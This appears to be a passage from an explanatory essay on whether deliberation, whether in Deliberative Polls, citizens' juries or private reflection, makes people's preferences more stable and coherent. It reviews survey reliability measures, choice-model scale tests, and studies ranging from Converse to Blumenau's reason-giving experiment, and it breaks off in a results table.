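# Whether deliberation makes individual preferences more coherent and stable

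## What coherent and stable preferences are, and how they are measured

A preference is stable if the person gives the same answer when asked again and nothing relevant has changed. A set of preferences is coherent if they are consistent with one another. Surveys often find that people's preferences are unstable or incoherent. One of the most popular proposed remedies is deliberation, which here means weighing reasons and information about a choice, in a group or alone.

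Ruth, an invented person, tells an interviewer in March that the government should raise income tax on high earners. In April, having learned nothing new about tax, she says the rate should stay where it is. She says that nobody in a rich country should go hungry, and then supports a cut in unemployment benefit. When asked to compare uses for an empty plot in her town, two at a time, she prefers a library to a playground, a playground to a car park, and a car park to a library.

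Ruth's two answers on tax bear on test-retest reliability, which is how closely answers to the same question agree on two occasions when the underlying opinion has not changed. Researchers usually report it as a correlation across many people or, for two-way questions, as the share who give the same answer twice. If Ruth had read a good book on tax in between, her two answers might instead show that she had learned something. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, add two more conditions: respondents must not remember the first asking, and those who drop out before the second must be as stable in their answers as those who stay. A long gap helps people forget the first asking, but it also leaves more time for events to change their opinions.

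Deliberation is partly meant to change minds, so a low correlation between answers before and after an event is not evidence of unreliability. To find out whether opinions have become more stable, a researcher has to ask the same questions twice after the event, and ideally twice before it as well.

Value-policy consistency is how far a person's policy preferences follow from the values and beliefs that person states. Ruth's support for the benefit cut could be consistent, even though it appears not to be, if she believes that lower benefits push people into work and leave fewer of them hungry. A fair measure therefore has to include questions about the beliefs that connect a person's values to their policy preferences.

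Constraint is how far a person's position on one issue predicts that person's position on others. The term comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) gives the example of a person who opposes expanding Social Security, the American public pension, and probably also opposes nationalising industry and steeply progressive income tax. Researchers usually measure constraint by correlations across people, so no single respondent has a score. A respondent might have an excellent private reason for an unusual combination of views but would still lower the correlation.

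Her choices about the empty plot violate transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C as well. No ranking of the three options fits her answers. Transitivity is the simplest test of choice consistency, which is how regularly a person's choices follow one underlying set of trade-offs. A related property, single-peakedness, applies to a group's rankings. They are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along one line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favorite on either side. A framing effect occurs when someone's answer changes because the description changes, even though the facts stay the same. Ruth might object to "raising taxes" but agree to "asking the highest earners to pay a little more".

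Answers like these cause trouble for preference learners, statistical or AI systems that infer what people want from their choices, ratings or rankings. Chatbot developers, for instance, ask annotators to compare or rate responses, then train a reward model to predict those judgments by giving each response a score. Scores always produce a ranking, so the model cannot represent a cycle like Ruth's. It also cannot distinguish a settled view from a passing one based on a single rating. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe an annotator who scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. That case is extreme, but in *PRISM*, the dataset it comes from, a fifth of the near-identical pairs rated by the same person received scores at least 15 points apart. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated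 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days and preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. Retests also miss consistent misreadings. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look perfectly reliable while rating something the developer did not ask about.

### Where the instability comes from

Converse analyzed three interviews with the same American voters, held about two years apart over four years. On a typical policy question, only about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by coin toss. Their first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did, which would not be expected if people had been changing their minds gradually.

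Converse concluded that the public divides into two groups on any given issue: people whose opinion never changes and people who answer at random. This "black and white" model gives a quick estimate of the first group's size on a two-sided question. If a share *s* have a fixed opinion and 65% of respondents take the same side in two interviews, then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.65, and *s* is 0.3. The model fitted almost perfectly on the most abstract question, which was about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. Converse estimated that under a fifth of the electorate had a fixed opinion on it. The model fitted other questions less well, and he allowed for a small third group who had really changed their minds. Researchers call the random answers nonattitudes, because the people who give them have no opinion on the matter.

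The instability also let him answer the worry about Ruth's private reasons. If people with low constraint held coherent but unusual sets of opinions, those opinions should at least have been stable over time, and they were not.

Christopher Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalyzed the same study and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to measurement error caused by vague questions. If everyone has a definite position and vague wording scatters their answers around it, the first answer will predict the third as well as the second does, because the scatter is fresh each time. The pattern that led Converse to a divided public therefore fits both accounts. Achen also estimated the size of the error and found that people differed only slightly in how well they understood the questions, which is hard to reconcile with a public made up of people whose answers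 are either perfectly firm or perfectly random. But Converse had already reported that the same questions produced much steadier answers among people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview, so bad wording is unlikely to explain all the inconsistency.

Neither account explains what happens in a person's head when the answer changes. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, complained that "measurement error" had become another name for unexplained variance. They proposed that most people hold conflicting considerations, meaning reasons for favouring one side of an issue or another. When asked a question, people average over whichever considerations come to mind, and recently used ones come to mind more easily. In May, one teacher in their 1987 data emphatically wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June,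 the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. On this view, the teacher had at least two opinions rather than a single attitude that the survey could measure.

John Zaller developed the idea at book length, and Blumenau (2025), in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, writes it out. If a person samples *J* considerations *v* about a policy, the answer *V* is their average:

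*V* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ⱼ) / *J*, with variance σ²/*J*

Here σ² is the variance of that person's considerations. An answer based on four considerations instead of one has a quarter of the variance, so the typical change between askings is half as large. Anything that brings more considerations to mind, as deliberation can, should therefore make answers steadier, even if it persuades nobody.

The formula assumes that the draws are independent, but there is reason to doubt this. The teacher showed no conflict within either interview, only between them, and Zaller and Feldman found this pattern to be general. How mixed a person's considerations were within one interview hardly predicted whether the answer would change, but how mixed they were across both interviews did. They suspected that a person who starts thinking about "bloated government" falls into a mindset that blocks considerations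 on the other side. If so, five reasons listed in one sitting may carry little more information than one draw, and the variance will fall more slowly than σ²/*J*.

Recent experiments by Jenke and King suggest that some instability remains even when a question is well worded and the person has a real opinion. They asked people the same two-way question twice within one survey, with a few similar questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 per cent changed their answer. Four improvements in question wording made no significant difference. Asking the same priming question before each of the two also made no significant difference, which counts against the sampling model, at least for questions of this kind. In one test, they told respondents that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice and asked them to vote in four separate races. The best policy was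 to vote for A every time, but 45 per cent did not. Jenke and King attribute a large part of survey instability to "intrinsic human stochasticity", a randomness in how people turn beliefs into choices. Instability was about 50 per cent among people who spent two seconds on a question, fell to about 22 per cent at ten seconds, and then levelled off.

Most of these questions concerned invented candidates, so the 23 per cent figure may not apply to questions about tax policy. But if any part of it cannot be eliminated, deliberation cannot make answers perfectly repeatable.

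Noise on this scale also produces cycles in people whose underlying rankings are consistent. Suppose Ruth ranks the library first, the playground second and the car park third, and in each comparison picks the option she ranks higher with probability *p*, independently of the other comparisons. She will reverse her choice on a repeated question with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and her choices across the three pairs will form a cycle with probability *p*(1 − *p*), half as often. At a reversal rate of 23 per cent, she would produce a cycle about one time in nine, so a single cycle is weak evidence that she has no ranking.

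### What noise does to correlations

Response noise, the part of an answer that varies by chance from one asking to the next, lowers constraint too. Converse noticed that an unstable opinion puts a ceiling on how strongly it can correlate with anything else, even a perfectly stable opinion. The exact relation is the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

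Reliability here is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people. Independent noise in two answers increases the standard deviation of each but does not change their covariance. This weakens their correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations.

Suppose opinions on tax and on benefits have a true correlation of 0.5. If both questions have a reliability of 0.5, the researcher will observe a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.25. If both reliabilities rise to 0.7, the observed correlation rises to 0.5 × √(0.7 × 0.7), or 0.35. Measured constraint is then 40% higher, even though the relationship between the opinions themselves has not changed.

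Under the sampling model, this would not take much deliberation. Suppose considerations vary as much within one person as average positions vary between people. Reliability is then *J*/(*J* + 1), and a true correlation of 0.5 produces the following observed correlations.

| Considerations averaged (*J*) | Reliability of each answer | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
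| 3 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

In the worked example, going from one consideration to three produces slightly more than the entire gain. Something similar may have happened without deliberation in American election surveys, where voters' opinions seemed to become more consistent around 1964. Erikson (1978), in *Response to the Page-Sears Memorandum on Issue Voting*, pointed out that the survey had just switched from agree/disagree items to choices between stated alternatives, and that better questions produce stronger correlations by themselves.

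Researchers can correct an observed correlation for measurement error by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Achen did this using reliabilities he had estimated from three rounds of interviews. If researchers report only that correlations rose after deliberation, readers cannot tell whether opinions were reorganised or answers just became less noisy.

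Correction works only if the noise in one answer is unrelated to the noise in the other, and sometimes the two are related. Zaller and Feldman cite experiments in which people's reports of their own finances correlated more strongly with their ratings of politicians in office when interviewers asked the two questions close together. An idea people had used for the first answer was still on their minds for the second. Shared noise like this raises a correlation, and a weekend spent on one set of arguments could plausibly create some.

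### Three treatments

The Deliberative Poll is the most researched format. Sturgis (2005), in *A different take on the deliberative poll*, calls it perhaps the most ambitious remedy yet proposed for the weak and changeable answers of an uninformed public. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab explains in *What is Deliberative Polling?* that organisers first survey a random sample, then invite its members to spend a weekend together. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and draw up questions there to ask competing experts and politicians. Afterwards they retake the survey individually, with no need to agree.

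A citizens' jury is smaller, commonly a dozen to two dozen people who meet over several days. They hear and question witnesses, then write joint recommendations. This matters for measuring preferences because jurors have to bargain over the text, so it records the group's position, which may differ from what any one of them would say alone.

In private reflection, people deliberate alone. A researcher may ask respondents to think carefully and write down their reasons before answering, as Blumenau did, and may also give them something to read. This method is attractive partly because a questionnaire prompt costs less to provide to millions of people than a weekend event.

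A Deliberative Poll delivers information, other people's arguments, expert testimony, a moderator's steering and many hours of attention at once. If participants end up with more coherent preferences than a comparison group, any of these could be responsible. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002) already raised this problem in *Considered Opinions*, their report on the first Deliberative Poll, a British event about crime. They asked how far changes of view depended on the small groups and how far on what participants had learned.

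### Working out a view or taking one over

Suppose Ruth goes to such a weekend and comes home with views on tax and benefits that fit together, match her values and are still the same in June. She may have worked out what she thinks, or she may have adopted a view from the briefing, the experts or the more confident members of her group. Either way, she would score better on nearly every measure.

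Converse thought that most constraint arises when a few people assemble ideas into packages and everyone else receives them as natural wholes. They learn which ideas go together, but only some learn why. He expected people who adopted a package to agree more closely on its implications than if each had worked them out alone, so copying would raise constraint.

There is older evidence that answering questions can make people's later answers more consistent, with or without a cue about how the answers fit together. The psychologist William McGuire scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students, without telling them that the items were connected or what to conclude. When the students answered again a week later, their answers were more logically consistent. Vincent Price found that asking people to place themselves on a liberal-conservative scale made their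 next answers on policy more ideologically consistent, provided they already leaned one way. In his study, the scale was the dimension along which people sorted their answers.

In the sampling model, Ruth's answers might have become more stable because she drew on more of the considerations she already had, or because the weekend gave her new ones. Since recently heard ideas come to mind most easily, a view based on new considerations should look most stable on the Sunday afternoon, when the organisers hand out the final questionnaire. New considerations are not a fault in themselves, since Ruth may have lacked a fact that she would have wanted to know. It is harder to establish whether an equally balanced briefing built around other considerations would have led her to the same view.

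## Whether people give the same answers again after deliberating

Suppose Ruth spends a weekend deliberating in May, and researchers survey the participants once before it and once after it. Many studies of deliberation do no more than this. The correlation between the two surveys mixes two things:

*r* = *s* × √(ρ_before × ρ_after)

Here *r* is the correlation between people's answers at the two dates, *s* is the correlation between their underlying opinions at those dates, and each ρ is the reliability of the answers in one survey. An event that changes many minds lowers *s*, and one that merely confuses people lowers ρ_after, so either can produce the same *r*.

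### What a third and a fourth survey add

With three surveys, researchers can separate change from noise, at least for the middle one. They have to assume that the noise in each survey is independent of the noise in the others, and that opinions in survey 3 depend on opinions in survey 1 only through those in survey 2. The three correlations are then:

*r*₁₂ = *s*₁₂ × √(ρ₁ρ₂)

*r*₂₃ = *s*₂₃ × √(ρ₂ρ₃)

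*r*₁₃ = *s*₁₂ × *s*₂₃ × √(ρ₁ρ₃)

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels everything except the reliability of survey 2:

*r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃ = ρ₂

Opinion change cancels out, so the formula works even when many people have changed their minds. But it can't estimate the reliability of the first or third survey. ρ₁ appears only in combination with *s*₁₂, so unreliable answers in survey 1 look the same as a large change of mind before survey 2. A common solution is to assume that all three surveys are equally reliable, but then the data can't be used to test whether deliberation raised reliability.

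To compare reliability before and after an event, researchers therefore need two surveys on each side. They use surveys 1 to 3 to estimate the reliability of survey 2, the last before the event, and surveys 2 to 4 to estimate the reliability of survey 3, the first after it. In the example below, reliability rises from 0.5 before the event to 0.7 after it.

| Surveys | What happens in between | Correlation of opinions | Correlation of answers |
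|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A few quiet weeks | 0.90 | 0.450 |
| 2 and 3 | The event | 0.60 | 0.355 |
| 3 and 4 | A few quiet weeks | 0.90 | 0.630 |
| 1 and 3 | Quiet weeks, then the event | 0.54 | 0.319 |
| 2 and 4 | The event, then quiet weeks | 0.54 | 0.319 |

A researcher who compares the correlation across the event, 0.355, with the earlier correlation, 0.450, might conclude that deliberation made opinions less stable. The formula gives the true values, 0.50 (0.450 × 0.355 / 0.319) and 0.70 (0.355 × 0.630 / 0.319).

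Without survey 1, the remaining three surveys still give a reliability of 0.70 for the survey just after the event, but the one before it could have had almost any reliability. The researcher learns only that ρ₂ × *s*₂₃² is 0.18. That fits the true values, a reliability of 0.5 and an opinion correlation of 0.6, but it fits a reliability of 0.9 and an opinion correlation of about 0.45 equally well, which would mean the event made answers less reliable.

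A control group can replace the missing survey. If researchers randomly choose who attends and survey both groups once before the event and twice after, they can compare the reliability of the middle survey between the groups. The control group also shows how much answers change because of the news or because people have seen the questions before.

The formula can mislead when its assumptions fail. If the weekend sways Ruth but she returns to her old view by July, her July answer will resemble her April answer more than the model allows. That raises *r*₁₃ and lowers the estimate, so a sincere but short-lived opinion counts as noise. If people instead repeat answers they remember, the estimate rises.

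### Follow-up surveys after a poll and two juries

*Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening* (Jensen, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) came close to the full design. The Danish poll brought 89 people together online for one Sunday. Participants answered 14 opinion questions when they signed up, at the start and end of the day, and a month later. By the second survey they had seen a 20-minute video on the benefits and harms of screening, and most had also watched it at home beforehand.

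For 11 of the 14 questions, answers correlated more strongly between the second and third surveys than between the first and second. Jensen and colleagues took this as a sign of increasing stability, but the same pattern would probably have appeared even if reliability had stayed the same. Participants did almost all their learning between the first two surveys, when the share with a high level of knowledge rose from 1 to 56 per cent. That share did not rise significantly during the day of discussion, so participants had most reason to change their minds before the second survey. The second and third surveys were also only hours apart, so some people may have remembered their answers from that morning.

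Four surveys allow a better test of the discussion alone. The first three give the reliability of answers after the video, and the last three give it after the discussion. No combination gives the reliability before the video, and there was no control group. The estimates would also be imprecise. In a sample of 89, a correlation of 0.355 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.52, and the formula combines three such correlations.

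For every question, the Danish participants' answers correlated more strongly on average between neighbouring surveys than between surveys further apart. Converse had found no such pattern among American voters. This is better evidence that the Danish participants' opinions really moved, and they seem to have changed step by step. However, two of the neighbouring surveys were taken on the same day, which probably exaggerates the difference in correlation.

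*Assessing the impact of deliberative processes on the views of participants* (Stafinski, Menon and Yasui, 2012) reports on two citizens' juries about how to distribute health care. Jurors answered the same questionnaire before the jury, directly after it and six weeks later. They rated, ranked and chose between groups of patients who differed in age, current health, life expectancy without treatment and how much they would gain from treatment.

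The jurors' ratings did not change significantly, but in one jury the rankings of two of the four characteristics did. The choices changed most. In both juries, answers to several choice questions changed significantly between the first two questionnaires, and fewer changed over the next six weeks. Stafinski and colleagues concluded that jurors kept their informed views. This is useful evidence against the worry that views based on newly heard considerations will fade once people go home, but it is weaker evidence about reliability. An average can stay the same while half the jurors switch one way and half the other, and in groups as small as juries a real shift can easily fail to reach significance.

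### How many people change their answers anyway

Health economists have reason to worry about unstable answers because governments use the public's valuations of illnesses to decide which treatments to fund. Researchers usually collect those valuations in a single interview, with no time for reflection. In one method, the person trade-off, they ask how many people with one condition a health service would have to treat to do as much good as treating a given number with another.

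Robinson and Bryan, in *Does the Process of Deliberation Change Individuals’ Health State Valuations?*, asked people to value health states before and after a discussion, and 74 per cent changed their valuations. They suggest that a changed answer could mean either that the method is bad at measuring a valuation people already have, or that people construct the valuation while they think and talk, in which case deliberation should change it. Participants' own accounts of the exercise gave some support to the second explanation.

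To interpret the 74 per cent, it would also help to know how many people would have changed their answers after a short break without deliberation. The nearest thing to a baseline comes from choice experiments, surveys in which people choose repeatedly between packages that differ in several features, so that researchers can infer how much each feature matters to them. Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests*, asked 1,000 people in Switzerland about upgrading sewage works to remove traces of chemicals from rivers. Each person made six choices between two policies and no change. The researchers sent the same six choices to the same people after 6 and 24 months, with no deliberation in between. They also repeated one choice within the original survey for 250 people.

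| Interval between askings | Share of choices that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| Within one survey | 80% |
| 6 months | 63% |
| 18 months | 61% |
| 24 months | 59% |

In two earlier environmental surveys that Brouwer and colleagues cite, people repeated 59 and 57 per cent of their choices after about a year. People who chose at random, but picked "no change" as rarely as the Swiss respondents did, would have repeated about 40 per cent.

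The rate of matching answers hardly falls between 6 and 24 months. If people had been steadily changing their minds about rivers, the rate should have kept falling, so most of the mismatch looks like response noise. The rate falls more, from 80 to 63 per cent, between a repeat in the same sitting and one six months later. Zaller and Feldman's account would predict this, because someone who answers twice in one sitting is likely to draw on the same considerations both times.

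Without deliberating, 80 per cent of Swiss respondents changed at least one of their six choices when asked again after six months. The tasks and intervals differ too much for a direct comparison with the person trade-off, but a figure of 74 per cent is clearly not enough to show that discussion caused the changes. Robinson and Bryan's stronger evidence is that the average valuation also changed, since independent noise tends to cancel out in an average.

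*Effect of Reflection and Deliberation on Health State Values* reports another British experiment, in which the changes did cancel out. Before and after a group discussion, 57 people valued states of ill health using the time trade-off, in which people say how many years of life they would give up to spend the rest in full health. Individuals' values changed a great deal, but the averages did not. Noise would produce this result, but so would a discussion that gave some people good reason to raise their values and others good reason to lower them. A group that answered twice without talking could have helped tell these explanations apart, because if the changes were only noise, that group's values should have changed about as much. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who wants to know what a particular person prefers, though not to a health service that uses only the average.

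Even as a baseline, published repeat rates probably overstate how consistent the whole population is. In a survey for *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments* (2015), people who agreed to a retest after six months had already been more consistent than the others the first time. Follow-ups of deliberative events may well have the same bias, because only some participants still answer questionnaires six weeks later.

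### Whether choices become less random

Researchers can also look for steadier preferences without repeating any question. They estimate how closely people's choices follow one set of trade-offs. In the usual model, each option has a value *V*, which adds up its features using weights β. Each time people choose, a random error disturbs these values, and they pick whichever option comes out ahead. In a logit model, the probability of choosing A over B is:

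*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(*V*_A − *V*_B)))

The scale parameter λ is larger when the errors vary less. Suppose A is better than B by one unit of value. With λ = 1, a person picks A 73 per cent of the time and would make the same choice twice 61 per cent of the time. With λ = 2, those figures rise to 88 and 79 per cent. With λ = 0, the choice is random and both figures are 50 per cent.

Because λ multiplies *V*, which is made of the weights β, researchers can estimate only the product λβ from the choices. A juror who cares a lot about waiting times but answers carelessly will produce the same pattern as one who cares a little and answers carefully. No amount of data from a single sample can separate λ from β, so researchers normally set λ to 1 and report the product as the estimated preferences.

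If people's trade-offs stay the same between two surveys and only the randomness in their answers changes, every estimated weight should grow or shrink by the same factor. For example, if the weights were 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 before an event and 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6 after it, the scale ratio would be 1.5. If the weights after the event were instead 1.5, 0.6 and 0.2, no single ratio would fit, because people's priorities would have changed.

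Brouwer and colleagues applied a standard version of this test, which Swait and Louviere devised. The researcher first fits a separate model to each survey, then fits a pooled model that uses one set of weights but lets the scale differ between surveys. If the pooled model fits much worse, the weights, the scale or both may have changed, and the test cannot show which. If it fits about as well, the researcher can then test whether the scale differs.

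For the 304 people who answered again after six months, the two separate models had a combined log-likelihood of −2,592.5 (−1,287.1 and −1,305.4). The pooled model had a log-likelihood of −2,594.2, hardly any worse (*p* = 0.98). Forcing the scale to be equal as well made almost no difference (*p* = 0.57). So the test detected no change in trade-offs or randomness, although more than a third of the individual choices had changed. Among the 131 people who answered all three surveys, however, the test rejected equal weights over the first six months (*p* = 0.026), but not over longer periods.

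The procedure gives a clean comparison of scale only when preferences stay the same. This is a problem for studying deliberation, which can change people's priorities.

For *Stability of Stated Preferences* (2023), Luyten and Kessels asked people in Flanders in December 2019 which vaccination programmes deserved public money, then repeated the survey in April 2020, during the first Covid-19 lockdown, when the media were covering infectious disease continuously. They thought that familiarity with the subject might make preferences more pronounced. In the second survey, respondents put more weight on eradicating a disease and on certainty that a vaccine works, and less on the number of deaths it would prevent. But the difference in scale, which reflects how pronounced preferences are, was minor. Nobody organised balanced briefings or discussions, so the study tested the effect of attention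 without much deliberation. It also shows that priorities can shift between two surveys without any intervention by researchers, which is a good reason to have a control group.

### Two measures that disagree

The organisers of two Australian citizens' juries used a control group and measured consistency in more than one way. The juries, which met for three days in Brisbane and one day in Adelaide, considered who should have priority for weight-loss surgery. Twenty-eight jurors completed a choice experiment before and immediately after their jury. The control group, 21 people who had volunteered but did not take part in a jury, completed it twice, about a week apart. In the experiment, participants chose between the two hypothetical patients in each of 18 pairs. The patients differed in seven features, such as how obese they were, whether they already had related illnesses and how long they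 had waited. A nineteenth pair repeated an earlier one with the patients in reverse order.

Jurors made the same choice in both surveys on an average of 12.5 of the 18 pairs, compared with 14.4 for the controls. This is expected if the witnesses and discussions changed some jurors' minds. The result for the repeated pair is more surprising. The two groups were about equally consistent on it before the jury, but afterwards 61 per cent of jurors gave the same answer to both versions, compared with 90 per cent of controls and the 50 per cent expected from random answers.

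The scale comparison gave the opposite result. Jurors' weights were about 12 per cent larger after the jury than before, which suggests that they chose less randomly, while the controls' weights shrank to 72 per cent of their earlier size. The researchers suggested that jurors were tired when they answered the repeated question, or that their views had become more nuanced, so that they no longer clearly preferred either option in a closely matched pair. Tiredness alone does not explain the conflicting results, because tired people should also choose more randomly on the other 18 pairs.

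Agreement among the jurors may explain it better. The researchers fitted one set of weights to each group, and a model of this kind treats differences between people as randomness. If every juror picks the patient they favour 90 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of jurors favour patient A, then A receives 58 per cent of the choices. If discussion raises the share who favour A to 80 per cent without making any juror more consistent, A receives 74 per cent of the choices, and the model's estimate of λ(*V*_A − *V*_B) rises from 0.32 to 1.05.

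People who have listened to the same witnesses for three days might easily converge like this. This is only a possibility in the Australian case, but it would allow the scale to rise even as individual jurors gave the same answers less often. Brouwer and colleagues used a mixed logit model, which removes much of this problem by letting weights vary from person to person, but is harder to fit to 28 people.

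The groups were also small, so chance could explain much of the difference between them. On the repeated pair, the percentages amount to 17 of 28 jurors and 19 of 21 controls. The organisers had not assigned people to the two groups at random. Jurors moved patients with existing illnesses above those with very severe obesity, and the controls made the reverse swap. Since the controls' priorities changed even though they had heard no witnesses, deliberation may not account for all of the jurors' swap.

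Jurors cared about much the same criteria before and after deliberating, and their final ranking differed from that of 1,994 members of the public only in that two items had swapped places.

Workshops in Ireland produced a more favourable result. In *Do We Choose Differently after a Discussion?*, Aanesen, Armstrong and Van Rensburg (2021) gave participants information and a chance to discuss it, and had them complete a choice experiment individually before and after the discussion. Preferences changed on average and became more consistent. Because the preferences changed, the greater consistency is hard to distinguish from stronger feelings or closer agreement among participants. It may also have come from practice with the questions, which a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out.

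Aanesen and colleagues unexpectedly found that participants who said they were very certain of their first choices changed more after the discussion than those who were less certain. In the Swiss survey, by contrast, people who felt sure of a choice were more likely to repeat it months later. The two findings are compatible. An answer given with certainty may contain little noise, so that people repeat it if nothing happens in between, but they may still change it when they hear a good argument. There may also be a statistical reason for the first finding. People who choose almost at random have no clear pattern of preferences, so any change in that pattern is harder to detect.

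### People who start with no opinion

All these comparisons assume that people had an opinion to begin with, but most people in a recent experiment with a Dutch pension fund did not. For *Investor Democracy*, Bauer, Cooper and colleagues (2026) invited randomly selected members of the fund to spend three days learning about and discussing sustainable investment. The members heard from experts on topics they had helped choose, and drew up recommendations for the board. Forty-three completed the survey at the end of the last day.

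Before the event, 67 per cent of participants did not know whether the fund should invest more or less sustainably, or had no opinion. Afterwards, that share fell to 16 per cent, and the share who wanted more sustainable investment rose from 24 to 63 per cent. Among people who already had an opinion, support for more sustainable investment rose from 71 to 80 per cent, which was not a significant change. Bauer and colleagues concluded that deliberation mainly helps people who are unsure and has little effect on considered views.

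That could be right, but only about fourteen people had an opinion at the start, and most of them already favoured the side that gained support. A test on so few people would detect only a very large shift. The researchers also surveyed the members only once before and once after, so nobody knows whether someone who formed a view on the third day would have given the same answer a month later. In the Danish poll, researchers did follow people for a month, and "don't know" answers became rarer there too, by 27 percentage points on the cost of screening. New opinions like these make reliability harder to calculate. If researchers leave out people who answered "don't know", their later surveys include people whom the earlier ones excluded, and those people's opinions may well be the least settled.

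The share of members willing to accept a lower pension for the sake of sustainable investment fell only slightly, from 56 per cent before the event to 53 per cent after it, but their reasons changed a lot. Before the event, 35 per cent of all members chose a moral reason that applied whether or not the investment had any effect, and 21 per cent chose its direct benefit to society or the environment. Afterwards, 9 per cent chose the moral reason and 44 per cent chose the direct benefit. About twice as many members were pessimistic as optimistic about financial returns both before and after the event, although far fewer said afterwards that they did not know. A single retest figure for "preferences" would not show that people's reasons changed much more than their willingness to accept a lower pension.

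The board then asked the wider membership to vote on one of the recommendations, an expansion of investments chosen for their social or environmental impact. Bauer and colleagues randomly chose some of the 13,619 voters to read that most participants in the three-day event supported the expansion. This raised the share voting for it by 7.5 percentage points. Other voters read the same information attributed to ordinary members, and they responded about as strongly. The three days of deliberation therefore made the recommendation little or no more persuasive, and these voters seem to have been influenced by learning that other members were in favour.

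## Whether thinking alone about reasons makes attitudes steadier

If private thought produces most of the effects of a citizens' jury or a Deliberative Poll, governments could add a survey question instead of holding the event. The political theorist Robert Goodin, whose work Blumenau set out to test, argues that people must ultimately weigh reasons in their own heads, and that talking to others is only one way to get them to do it.

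If reasons determine attitudes, as in the sampling model, asking Ruth to write down her reasons before she answers a question on income tax should make her answer steadier and strengthen its correlation with her other answers. A reason she has written down for one policy, such as that the poor don't have enough to live on, may also seem relevant to her when she considers the next.

Many psychologists think that people usually have an immediate feeling first and then look for reasons to defend it. On their account, asking Ruth for more reasons produces a longer defence of the same answer about the tax. She might also notice that all her reasons support the same side and decide that she has been too moderate, which would push people's opinions further apart. The sampling model instead implies that opinions should move closer together, because some of the apparent disagreement between people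 is noise.

### A minute's thought about each issue

In January 2022, Blumenau surveyed 3,010 people in the UK. Each person answered questions on four of six issues: unemployment support, the top rate of income tax, the minimum wage, zero-hours contracts (which guarantee no minimum amount of work), transgender rights and offensive speech. A randomly chosen half just picked one of five positions on each issue. The other half first had to think carefully and write down as many reasons as possible for their view. In May and June, 2,545 of them answered the same questions again, and those who had given reasons the first time did so again. Blumenau also recruited 1,438 new people and divided them in the same way.

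The reason-givers spent a median of 69 seconds on each issue before choosing a position, including typing time, compared with 6 seconds in the control group. Their answers were no steadier. The correlation between answers in the two surveys, averaged across the six issues, was only 0.007 higher for reason-givers (95 per cent interval −0.039 to 0.049). Stability did not increase significantly on any issue, and the reason-givers seemed less stable than the control group on zero-hours contracts.

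This effect is much smaller than the sampling model would predict. Suppose again that considerations vary as much within one person as average positions vary between people. If underlying opinions stay the same, averaging three considerations instead of one raises the test-retest correlation from 0.50 to 0.75. Even the top of Blumenau's interval would raise it only to 0.549, equivalent to averaging about 1.2 considerations. Some people will really have changed their minds between January and May, which reduces the expected gain, but not by enough to matter. If underlying opinions at the two dates correlated at 0.8, going from one consideration to three would still add 0.20.

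The model does better if, as Zaller and Feldman suspected, the considerations a person thinks of in one sitting tend to favour the same side. If they have a correlation of *c* with each other, then:

variance of the answer = σ² × (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*J*)

When *c* is 0, this is the original σ²/*J*. When *c* is 0.8, averaging four considerations instead of one reduces the variance by only 15 per cent. Reliability rises from 0.50 to 0.54, a gain too small for Blumenau's experiment to detect. Ruth's reasons would still determine her answer, but her frame of mind that day would determine which reasons she found, so finding more of them on the same day would make her answer only slightly steadier.

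Blumenau also raises the possibility that people average over the same considerations every time. Reasons would then cause attitudes, but reflection would have no sampling to improve, and the instability would have to come from another source, such as the randomness that Jenke and King describe. Blumenau therefore treats the result as evidence against the sampling model, but not as strong evidence that reasons never cause attitudes.

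People may not have thought of many reasons. The median response was between 15 and 22 words long, depending on the issue, which is enough for perhaps two. However, the results were much the same among people who spent longer on the task, and among people who pay little attention to politics, who should have gained most from searching for reasons. In Jenke and King's surveys, instability stopped falling after about ten seconds of thought, which is another hint that extra time has limited value.

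The reason-givers repeated the exercise just before answering the second survey, so both sets of answers should have benefited, even if the effect of the first minute's thought wore off during the four or five months between surveys. Organisers of a citizens' jury, however, hope that participants will still hold their considered views months later without being prompted to reflect again. Because the reason-givers were prompted both times, the surveys don't show whether private reflection can achieve this. To find out, researchers would have to ask people for reasons in January and only for their positions in May.

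Dropout probably didn't hide a benefit either. Writing reasons takes effort, so the least motivated participants asked to write them may have left the study, which should have made the remaining group look more stable. Blumenau's findings also held up after an adjustment for dropout.

### A small and puzzling gain in constraint

Giving reasons may have affected constraint. The table shows how much higher the average correlation between issues was among reason-givers than in the control group, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

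| | First sample, January | Same people, May and June | New sample, May and June |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 pairs of issues | 0.086 (0.013 to 0.149) | 0.100 (0.019 to 0.175) | 0.005 (−0.067 to 0.090) |
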